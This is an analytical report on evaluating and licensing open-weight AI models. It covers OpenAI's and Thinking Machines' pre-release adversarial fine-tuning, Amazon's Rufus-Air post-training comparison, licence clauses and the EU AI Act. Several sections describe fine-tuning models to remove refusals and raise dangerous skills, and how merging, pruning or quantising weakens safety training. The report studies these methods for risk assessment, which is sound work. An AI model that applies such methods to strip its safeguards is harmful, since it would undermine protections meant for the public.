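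METR remained dissatisfied with the definition of High because OpenAI had not published which expert scores a model would have to exceed. The result can depend on which scores are used. On practical laboratory knowledge, all the models in the model card beat 63%, the score at the 80th percentile of individual experts, but none beat 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can check that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but without the thresholds they can't check how close either model came to High.

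The review was also narrow. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account of the review, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Inkling and the case for releasing in stages

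In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only frontier open-weight model with published results of adversarial fine-tuning done before release. That July, the American AI company Thinking Machines released the open-weight model Inkling and described a similar test of it and the smaller Inkling-Small.

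Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of evidence. The company tested the models itself on dangerous knowledge, misuse and harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

| Organisation | Subject of its tests |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users |
| FAR.AI | Cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
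| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being in a test |

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests of dangerous skills, where they remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to "add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose".

The evidence for this is weaker than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines gives no scores in this account and doesn't name the models it used for comparison, so readers can't check how close the results were. It describes the fine-tuning as an attempt to find worst-case capabilities, but mentions only training the model to comply. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become more skilled in each field. That training added little in cybersecurity, and it might have added little to Inkling too, but Thinking Machines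 reports no experiment testing this.

Thinking Machines also bases its conclusion on a comparison with models already available. It says it also considered whether Inkling could make existing dangers easier to exploit because it handles images and audio or is easy to customise. The company acknowledges that the comparison argument has limits, and it expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

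For such models, it proposes widening access in stages. A developer might first offer the model as an online service to selected users, including people who defend computer systems, and then as a monitored service for everyone. The developer might also let approved users fine-tune the model on its servers and give safety researchers direct access to the weights. It would publish the weights last, and only if the evidence supported doing so. The main argument is that a company can withdraw an online service or change its safeguards, but nobody can recall downloaded weights.

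The fine-tuning stage is the most relevant to a missing training stage, because the developer can see what other people make from the model before losing control of it. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. The company counts its ability to maintain guardrails as an advantage, but this conflicts with using the stage to observe realistic misuse. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer with that aim would normally leave fine-tuning data unrestricted at this stage. A developer that blocks more learns less about what would happen after an open release.

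Thinking Machines leaves several practical questions open, including what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage or prevent it from doing so. It promises a more detailed framework.

### Rufus-Air: an outside team repeats the whole of post-training

OpenAI and Thinking Machines started from models that had already been through post-training, but a team of 22 people at Amazon started from a base model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes how the team put GLM-4.5-Air-Base, published by the Chinese company Z.ai, through eight stages of post-training. The base model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token.

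Chang and colleagues began with SFT on nine million public examples. Six RL stages followed, for reasoning, programming, following instructions, using tools, working as a coding agent and searching the web. The last stage was RLHF, to improve open-ended answers. They put the rewards that are hardest to exploit first, so that the model spent less time training on those it could more easily learn to exploit.

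Z.ai had also published its own finished version, GLM-4.5-Air, so Chang and colleagues could test both under the same conditions. They also tested INTELLECT-3, which the company Prime Intellect had trained from the same base. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air (vendor) | Rufus-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 73.9 | 75.6 | 72.4 |
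| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 86.5 | 86.7 | 82.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 59.6 | 76.4 | 70.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 33.6 | 76.9 | 29.3 |
| Tau2-Telecom (customer service with tools) | 32.7 | 93.0 | 40.8 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 22.7 | 37.1 | 12.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 25.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 60.3 | 53.0 | 45.4 |

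Rufus-Air scored higher than the vendor's model on every test that Chang and colleagues report except creative writing.

### What the gap measures

Suppose Z.ai had published only the base model, and an evaluator had used Rufus-Air to estimate the scores of its finished model. The estimate would have been nearly right on AIME and within two points on GPQA, but 43 points too high on IFBench, 60 points too high on Tau2-Telecom and 7 points too low on creative writing. With INTELLECT-3, the estimate would have been much closer on IFBench and Tau2-Telecom, but 10 points too low on BrowseComp and 15 points too low on creative writing.

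The three models share a base, so the gaps between their scores reflect everything that came after it. Chang and colleagues write that the comparison isolates "the recipe". This is true if the recipe includes the data, computing power and choice of goals as well as the training method. The scores don't show the separate effect of any of these, or of a stage that Z.ai used and Amazon did not.

The close agreement on GPQA and AIME suggests that the base model largely determines a competently trained model's performance on scientific knowledge and competition mathematics, though three models is a small sample. Instruction following and tool use depended much more on who did the training. An outsider's substitute for a missing stage is therefore more likely to match the developer's results on science and mathematics than on instruction following and tool use.

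Chang and colleagues had no teacher model of their own, but many of the public examples they used contained answers from DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and other models. Training on these answers is a form of distillation, so some of Rufus-Air's abilities may not have been latent in the GLM base.

The test conditions probably favoured Rufus-Air in some rows. Chang and colleagues tested the models on customer service and computer tasks with the same software they had used to train Rufus-Air, and the other two models had not seen that software before. The training data also included a public set of dialogues named after the Tau2 benchmark, although their search found no copied test questions. In Tau2, an AI model plays the customer, and changing only that model could move a score by up to 23.7 points. All three models faced the same simulated customer, so the ranking is more reliable than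 the size of the 60-point gap.

The training stage a model has reached doesn't show how strong it is, so evaluators can't assume that a model without RL is weaker than one with it. After SFT alone, Amazon's model already scored 24 points higher than Z.ai's finished model, which had also been trained with RL, on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench. It scored almost 6 points lower on GPQA.

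### The cost of an outside attempt, and Beam's recipes

Chang and colleagues consider their method affordable for teams outside the leading laboratories. SFT used 512 NVIDIA H200 processors for about 13 days, or roughly 160,000 processor-hours, and each RL stage used 64 to 256 processors. Keeping thousands of isolated computers ready for the coding agent added about $10,000 a month to the cost. A large company can afford this, but few university groups could repeat the whole process to check a single release.

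The results of RL also depend on the skill of whoever runs it. Chang and colleagues found that details developers rarely publish, such as how the software passes text between training steps, could determine whether RL worked. An outsider who gets a poor result may not know whether the base model is weak or the training went wrong.

A developer can reduce that uncertainty by publishing its method, as Reflection AI did in October 2026 when it released its model Beam with post-training recipes. A recipe gives outsiders the order of the stages and the settings, so a team that follows it should come closer to the developer's result than one that has to guess. The team still needs suitable data and enough computing power. Its result is also a new model, which it must compare with the developer's model to confirm that the recipe has reproduced the original.

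### Why further training doesn't give a ceiling

Like other capability scores, a score after further training is a lower bound on what the weights can be trained to do. A score above a danger threshold shows that someone can make the weights dangerous, but a score below it doesn't rule this out, because a team with more money, better data or more skill might still get above the threshold.

The GLM models show how much higher another team can score from the same base. INTELLECT-3 had extensive post-training and scored 40.8% on Tau2-Telecom, while Rufus-Air reached 93.0%. Treating INTELLECT-3's score as the limit for the GLM base would have underestimated that limit by at least 52 points. Prime Intellect was not trying to maximise that score, so this isn't a failed worst-case test, but it shows how much the result depends on the training's goals. Rufus-Air's score isn't the limit either, because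 Chang and colleagues stopped training the coding agent when its computing budget ran out, not when it had stopped improving.

OpenAI's evidence is stronger because its researchers tried to maximise the dangerous skills and used several methods. When RL, SFT and repeated sampling all produce small gains, there is less likely to be an easy way to produce a large one. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless say they might have fallen short of the maximum because their training data was small and left out some skills, their tools were simple, and they did no additional pretraining. The model card likewise describes the scores on the hacking puzzles as likely lower bounds.

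These reassuring results shouldn't be applied to a model released without its RL stage. Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change in general ability because gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL. A checkpoint from before that training has more room to improve. Sampling many answers from the checkpoint to look for hidden ability takes less compute than training it further, but this too shows only a level the model can reach, which may not be its maximum.

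The resources available to others also grow after a release. A biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which an attacker could then start from. METR notes that this was outside the scenario OpenAI asked it to consider. New open models can also help people improve older ones, as gpt-oss did by generating some of Rufus-Air's training data. A worst-case estimate therefore applies to the resources assumed at the time of the test, and may need repeating later even though the weights haven't changed.

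### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems with managing open-weight models, four of which concern tests like OpenAI's. These tests have no standard procedure, and their results can change with the training data, the learning rate and other settings. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure an attacker's effort, which could be counted in training steps, tokens, computing power or working hours. A model that resists thousands of training steps isn't necessarily well protected, since those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues.

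Most tests also cover only fine-tuning. People can change a model by merging it with another, removing some of its parameters or storing the parameters in a more compact format, and each of these can weaken safety training. Testing every combination would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which few would reveal most of the danger. The problem is harder on platforms such as Hugging Face, which host thousands of modified models.

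Casper and colleagues also discuss whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents about it before pretraining. Thinking Machines hopes to do this in biology, where much of the knowledge depends on specific experimental findings. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that such filtering greatly reduced knowledge related to biological threats and that the effect lasted through considerable fine-tuning. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data was not reduced in this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by putting the data back, but still list additional pretraining among the methods that could raise the scores.

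Even successful filtering may not be enough once a model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test comparing how well large models with and without the background knowledge find and use such texts on realistic tasks.

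## Kimi K3, Llama and other licences: who may host, test and build on a model

Retraining a released model, as Amazon's team did with the GLM base, requires permission as well as computing power. The developer's licence sets out who may host the weights, change them or sell a service built on them. Few licences stop a university from testing a model privately, but more restrict companies that host models for others. This matters to evaluators because most of them can't run the largest open-weight models themselves.

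### What the Kimi K3 licence requires

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after it began offering the model through its own service. The licence gives anyone free permission to use, copy, modify, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model, subject to a few conditions. Everyone must obey applicable law and include the copyright and permission notice with any copy they distribute. The other two conditions, on hosting and branding, affect only larger companies.

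The hosting condition applies to "Model as a Service", which Moonshot defines as giving others access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data. The typical case is selling access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the model. The definition excludes products that use a model only inside a specific feature and services that just relay requests to models hosted by others. If a company or any of its affiliates runs a Model-as-a-Service business, and the group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or any model derived from it for any commercial purpose.

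This condition covers more than hosting K3. The $20 million threshold counts all of the group's revenue, and the wording doesn't require the Model-as-a-Service business to offer K3. Suppose a software company earns $50 million a year, sells API access to its own model, and wants to use K3 in a translation app. The app isn't Model as a Service, but the company still needs an agreement for it because it sells model access elsewhere and is over the threshold. It wouldn't need one if it sold no access to models.

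Under the branding condition, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only a similar branding condition to the MIT licence, so the hosting condition is new (Willison, 2026). Moonshot kept both conditions for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

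Neither condition applies to internal use, which Moonshot defines as use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. Publishing K3's outputs is therefore not internal use, but this matters only if one of the conditions would otherwise apply. A university that doesn't sell access to models can run K3, fine-tune it, publish the results and share the modified version without contacting Moonshot. A company that charges for audits can do the same, even with revenue above $20 million, if no company in its group sells access to models. An auditor owned by a large cloud company would need an agreement before giving a paying client a report that contained K3's outputs.

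### Testing K3 on someone else's computers

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot published the model in a compact number format. Holding the weights in memory would still take at least 20 processors with 80 gigabytes each; the Vector Institute needed eight of these for Grok-1. Fine-tuning usually takes far more memory. In the 16-bit format common in training, the parameters occupy about 5.6 terabytes, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, and the training software must also store other values for every parameter it updates.

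A well-funded laboratory could rent servers and load the weights itself. The hosting condition probably wouldn't affect the company renting out the servers, because it would be supplying machines, not access to a model. Most evaluators will find it easier to pay a host that already runs K3.

Almost every cloud company that resells models earns more than $20 million a year, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, so in practice these hosts need Moonshot's agreement. Seven of them offered K3 on the day of its release through OpenRouter, which relays requests to many hosts. Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. In August 2026, a Reuters report carried by Euronext cited unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. At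 Moonshot's price, that would be up to $4.50 per million output tokens. Amazon added K3 to its Bedrock service in September under a revenue-sharing arrangement, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026).

Evaluators who use a host depend on it to run the model correctly. Moonshot AI reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that users reported odd benchmark scores for its earlier model K2 Thinking, and that many of these cases came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then compared its own service with outside hosts and found widespread differences. It warned that users may be unable to tell a weakness in the model from a fault in the host's set-up.

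Moonshot published a set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model. The checks cover a host's sampling settings, image handling, long answers and use of tools. The long-answer check uses the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, because some memory faults and the damage from over-compressed weights don't show up in short tests. On Moonshot's own service, K2.6 averages 98.4% on these problems over 32 attempts each. If the same model scored 90% on another host, an evaluator should suspect the host before the weights. Running all the checks took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. To use the checks on K3, an evaluator would need reference scores for that model.

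Moonshot had more control over K3's hosts from the start. According to vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running models, hosts approved by Moonshot and the vLLM team began testing their set-ups before the weights were public. This probably prevented some errors, but it also gives Moonshot a say in who hosts the model that outsiders are testing. On its own service, Moonshot fixed K2 Thinking's temperature at 1.0 in thinking mode, so evaluators couldn't try the lower temperatures that sometimes raise a model's score. Sending the same questions to several hosts, and recording which host gave each answer, would help separate the model's behaviour from a host's mistakes.

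An evaluator with unpublished test questions has good reason to check whether the host shares any customer data with Moonshot. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*, relaying Reuters, lists data access and the auditing of token use among the unresolved issues in Moonshot's talks with American cloud companies.

The US government might also force American hosts to stop offering K3. Interconnected points out that an American host could previously download a Chinese model without dealing with its developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit such downloads, because they could count as exempt transfers of information. A contract with Moonshot is much easier to regulate. The government could block it under rules on technology transactions with foreign adversaries, or put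 Moonshot on a sanctions list. Evaluators who relied on an American host could then no longer repeat their tests there.

The hosting condition matters less when a model is small enough for evaluators to run on their own computers. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktops. Its licence has a $20 million threshold like K3's, but Financial Express describes the duty more narrowly, as applying to companies that offer the model or its outputs through an API or a similar service. An evaluator with two of these desktops could test Muse Spark Open even if no host had signed an agreement with Meta.

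### Territory, training and guardrails

Meta's Llama licences also have a threshold, but a much higher one. The Indian Express notes that a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate agreement, a condition that excludes almost no evaluators. A territorial exclusion affects far more of them. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants rights to use, reproduce, distribute and modify the models, but the accompanying use policy withholds these rights for multimodal models (those that also take images) from people living in the European Union and companies based there. The Open Source Initiative objects in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Llama 4 has the same exclusion.

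Llama 4 Maverick takes images, so a testing company in Paris has no licence to download and run it. The company may still use a product that someone else has built on Maverick, but any test of that product covers its filters and instructions as well as the weights. An American laboratory can run the downloaded weights and publish its results for European readers.

Several of Tencent's Hunyuan licences go further. They exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbid using or displaying the model's outputs there. Read literally, this could prevent a laboratory in Seoul from printing sample answers that a colleague generated in Singapore.

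xAI's 2025 licence for Grok 2 lets users fine-tune the model but forbids them to use it or its outputs to train other general-purpose models. An evaluator can therefore fine-tune Grok 2 to see how dangerous it could become, but may not train a smaller general-purpose model on Grok 2's answers to measure how much it learns. Llama 2 and Llama 3 came with a similar ban. Meta dropped it with Llama 3.1 in 2024, although TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes it as still in force. Meta now asks developers who distribute a model trained with Llama or its outputs to begin the model's name with "Llama".

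NVIDIA's earlier Open Model License was a greater problem for safety testing. A user's rights ended automatically if they bypassed one of the model's guardrails without replacing it with a similar one. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals. A laboratory that did the same to a model under NVIDIA's licence could have lost the right to use it. NVIDIA's new Open Model Agreement, dated 2 April 2026, permits commercial use and modification and has no guardrail condition (NVIDIA, 2026).

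The table shows which parts of an evaluator's work each clause affects.

| Clause | What it can prevent or complicate | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3: agreement for large sellers of model access | Testing through a host without an agreement; paid audits by a company that also sells model access | Running, fine-tuning, publishing and sharing by other evaluators |
| Llama: 700 million users | Work by a few of the largest technology companies | Nearly all evaluation |
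| Llama: EU exclusion for multimodal models | Running, fine-tuning or sharing the weights from the EU | Testing a product that someone else built |
| Hunyuan: excluded territories | Running the model or showing its outputs there | Work done and published elsewhere |
| Grok 2: no training of other general-purpose models | Distillation experiments | Fine-tuning Grok 2 for a test |
| NVIDIA before 2026: guardrails | Removing refusals, and perhaps jailbreak tests | Ordinary benchmarks |

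### Tests that a licence permits but discourages

A licence can make a test risky without forbidding it. Under NVIDIA's 2026 agreement, users must compensate NVIDIA for any third party's claim that arises from their use of the model or its outputs. Suppose a university illustrates the model's faults by publishing an answer that falsely accuses a real person, and that person sues NVIDIA. NVIDIA could ask the university to pay, even though the agreement allowed it to publish the answer. A cautious legal department might tell the researchers to leave such examples out.

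NVIDIA's agreement also ends a user's rights to a model if the user sues anyone claiming that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright. A newspaper could use the weights to check whether a model reproduces its articles, and publish the results. If it then sued for copyright infringement, it would lose its licence the day it filed and might have to stop testing when it needed more evidence.

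Unfamiliar wording can also deter people from using a model. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that custom model licences often contain elaborate use restrictions that "may be well intended in some cases but are difficult to interpret". A small research group may choose a model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence because it can't afford a lawyer to review a custom one. If many groups did this, models with custom licences would receive less outside testing, even where the licences permit it.

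Evaluators who test through a host must also follow the host's terms of service. Moonshot AI, for example, sets separate terms for its own service in *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026). A host may suspend an account after seeing hundreds of requests about weapons, even if they are part of a safety test.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a "safe harbor" to reduce this risk. AI companies would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing systems in good faith and reporting faults responsibly. That October, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from that law. The exemption would therefore have done little to prevent account suspensions. People who run downloaded weights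 on their own machines have no account to lose, which is one of the main advantages of open weights for safety testing.

### Can anyone own the copyright in weights?

Most of these licences assume that the developer owns something others need permission to copy, which is uncertain for weights. Copyright protects original human expression, but a training program calculates the weights, and nobody chooses the individual numbers. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data at that point" and contains no copyrightable work. Developers could reply that people chose the training data, architecture and training methods, and that these choices are creative enough for copyright protection. The code and documentation published with a model are easier to protect.

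If copyright doesn't cover weights, a developer has to rely on other rights, and each has limits. Trade secret law offers little protection for a file that anyone can download. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. NVIDIA tries to deal with this by stating in its agreement that anyone who uses the model accepts the terms. Moonshot's K3 licence has no such sentence. Like the MIT licence, it grants permission on conditions, and those conditions might be hard to enforce against someone who never needed permission.

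The same doubt affects the exclusion of Europeans from Llama's multimodal models. A laboratory in the EU that ran Maverick would infringe copyright only if Meta holds a copyright in the model, but few laboratories would want to be the test case. Large cloud companies also have reasons to sign an agreement with Moonshot whether or not the law requires one, since they gain technical help and a good relationship with the developer.

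The uncertainty also affects permissive licences. Apache 2.0 grants copyright and patent rights, so if weights are protected in some other way, a user may not know whether the licence covers them. The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW-1.1, released on 28 May 2026, to remove this doubt. TechTarget describes it as a single licence that grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in everything the developer publishes with a model. Users may modify and sell the model without publishing their changes, and their main duty is attribution. Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft helped develop the licence, and NVIDIA has adopted it for models including Alpamayo.

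OpenMDW does not require a developer to publish any particular component. NVIDIA could therefore apply it to Alpamayo 1 even though the released weights did not go through the RL stage described in the paper.

Like NVIDIA's agreement, OpenMDW ends a user's rights if they join a lawsuit claiming the model infringes a patent or copyright. TechTarget notes that similar clauses in open-source licences typically cover only patents. Fontana thinks some programmers may object to including copyright because they believe AI developers misused open-source code as training data. He sees no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0. An evaluator who has no plans to sue can run the same tests under either licence.

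### What happens to licence terms in practice

Licence restrictions often disappear as people build on a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets to models, and from models to applications. They collected records of 1.6 million models, searched GitHub for code that used the more popular ones, and found about 136,000 software projects. They then checked how often the type of licence stayed the same at each step.

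| Original licence type | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (changes must carry the same licence) | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning licences with use restrictions | – | 0.4% |

In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions that applied to the model. Jewitt and colleagues call these links violations, because machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. The figure probably overstates how often people break the rules, because a project may contain only a few lines of code that download a model by name, and a programmer can release those lines under the MIT licence without changing the model's terms. The study did not examine whether anyone used a model for a forbidden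 purpose. The study is better evidence that users of an application seldom see the model's restrictions.

Restrictions also often disappear when one model is built from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tended to change from commercial or restrictive to permissive or copyleft (copyleft licences require modified versions to stay open). Models under Google's Gemma licence or one of Meta's Llama licences often had descendants with more permissive labels. The study suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

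An evaluator therefore can't rely on the licence shown on a modified model's page. Suppose someone fine-tunes Maverick and labels the result Apache 2.0. A company in the EU still wouldn't have the rights that Meta withheld, and it would have to trace the model back to Maverick to find that out. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype program that compares the licences in such a chain and suggests compatible ones. It found a valid alternative licence for 86.4% of the licence conflicts in software applications.

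Permissive licences are the most common. Jewitt and colleagues classified the licences of about 605,000 models and found that 62.8% were permissive, 19.0% were machine-learning licences and about 3% were non-commercial. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) reports that open-source licences cover 61.5% of models and Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which forbid specified harmful uses, cover 12.1%. Both studies count a hobbyist's small experiment and a major release equally.

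Restrictions are more common among prominent models. According to TechTarget, Stephen O'Grady of the research firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found 40 that were not closed. Of those 40, half had openly licensed weights and half were in a category whose terms may restrict use. These counts do not show whether a restrictive licence reduces outside testing. Measuring that would require comparing how often researchers evaluate models of similar quality under different licences.

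### The developers' case and the case for permissive terms

Revenue is the clearest reason for K3's hosting condition. Training a model of this size is expensive, and without the condition other companies could sell access to it and keep all the money. Interconnected explains why Moonshot didn't keep K3 closed. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, while the later open ones made the company known abroad. Moonshot also had too little computing power to serve everyone, and paused new sign-ups after K3's launch. Large hosts can serve users on their own computers, and charging those hosts lets Moonshot still earn something from the model. Evaluators would be better off with K3 under this licence than with no release at all.

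Developers also use licence clauses to discourage misuse. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined 77 such clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 types. These clauses give a developer grounds to act against a company that breaks them openly, but they do little to stop a criminal working in private. Licence terms also disappear from later models and applications, which suggests that many users never read them.

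Moonshot instead changed the training data to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. Metro Libre reports that the company removed cybersecurity data, and that the released model solves 81% of the problems in an internal test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. A criminal can't ignore this measure as easily as a licence clause, but the licence lets anyone fine-tune the model, and someone with suitable data might restore some of the missing skill.

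Companies also use licences to limit their liability. Moonshot and NVIDIA both provide their models without warranty, and NVIDIA's compensation clause moves part of the remaining legal risk to users. Territorial exclusions may have a similar purpose, since a company that grants no rights in the EU has a stronger argument that it didn't offer the model there.

Permissive terms make outside testing simpler. A laboratory can run the model, retrain it, share the changed weights and let a commercial partner repeat the work under a licence its lawyers already know. Any company can host the model without the developer's approval, so evaluators can choose a host that has no contract with the company whose model they are testing. Some commercial developers accept such terms. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, and Meta put its smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases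 open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports.

But a permissive licence doesn't guarantee that hosts will run a model well. Moonshot found the differences between hosts while its licence still allowed anyone to host its models, and certified partners may run K3 more accurately than hosts Moonshot has never checked. Moonshot could make independent testing easier and still keep its revenue condition. It could extend the exemption for internal use to published evaluations and paid audits, and let any host serve evaluators without an agreement.

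## How the EU AI Act and other official definitions treat incomplete releases

The EU's AI Act also relieves developers of some documentation duties if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence. A checkpoint from before RL can qualify, because the conditions concern the licence and the information published with the weights, not the training stage. The official definitions of openness from the Open Source Initiative and the G7 ministers don't require intermediate checkpoints either.

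### Which duties the exemption lifts

The exemption is for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models that can do only a narrow range of tasks don't count, so Alpamayo 1, which writes only about driving, probably falls outside these rules. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

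| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (developers based elsewhere) | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
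| Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Never applied | Applies |

The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. Weights reveal little about the training data or copyright compliance, so the developer's duties on both remain.

A systemic risk is one specific to the most advanced models that could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Publishing such a model's weights makes it more transparent but no less capable, so the argument for the exemption doesn't extend to the risk duties. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining Llama 3.1, so the largest Llama 3.1 model would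 not qualify for the exemption under any licence unless Meta persuaded the Commission that it posed no systemic risk.

The technical documentation must describe how the developer trained and tested the model, which an evaluator of a partial release would want to know. But developers have to show it only to the authorities, and only on request, so outside evaluators would not see it even without the exemption.

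### What a release must offer to qualify

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The European Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use
- bans on redistributing the model
- an additional licence above a certain number of users
- separate commercial licences for specific uses

Llama's threshold of 700 million users clearly fails this test. Kimi K3's threshold is based on revenue, which isn't on the list. But the Commission also rules out licences that require payment for "use over a certain scale", so K3 probably fails too. A licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid especially dangerous uses, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

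The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. The guidelines don't require the developer to state which training stages the weights have been through.

A company might publish a language model after SFT under Apache 2.0, then add RL and sell the result through an online service. The licence qualifies, and the Commission also allows paid "premium versions" with advanced features as long as the free model remains usable. The company can therefore probably claim the exemption without releasing the weights of its best version. It must describe the free model's capabilities, but the guidelines don't address whether it can use the paid version's scores to do so. If it did, someone who downloaded the weights could be misled much as readers of Meta's Maverick announcement were.

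### Why two checkpoints count as one model

The Commission states explicitly that different stages of development are not different models, so the checkpoint from before RL and the finished version count as the same model. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes all later development by the same company or on its behalf, before or after release.

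Treating a model's checkpoints as one model makes sense for enforcement, because otherwise a developer could escape its duties by renaming each checkpoint, but the checkpoints may still behave differently.

Treating the released checkpoint and the later RL-trained version as one model could also affect the checkpoint's legal status. If pretraining and SFT take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and RL adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold for systemic risk. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, the whole model would then lose the exemption, including the checkpoint published before RL, even though that checkpoint's weights haven't changed. The Commission doesn't discuss such a case.

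A partial release may also bring the withheld version under the Act. In the legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, Zhang Ying (2026) argues that the Act has a gap because its duties begin only when a developer places a model on the market, leaving out models still in internal testing. But a developer places a model on the market when it uploads the weights for download in the EU. If it later adds RL and keeps the result on its own servers, that version is part of a model already on the market. Any risk duties the developer has should therefore cover the new version too.

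Models already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Grok-1 and Llama 4 Maverick, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That deadline covers a model's entire lifecycle, so it should still apply if xAI or Meta adds another training stage before then.

### When an outsider's RL stage makes it the provider

The Act places its duties on the provider, normally the company that develops a model and offers it under its own name. When someone else adds the missing stage, the European Commission considers them the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

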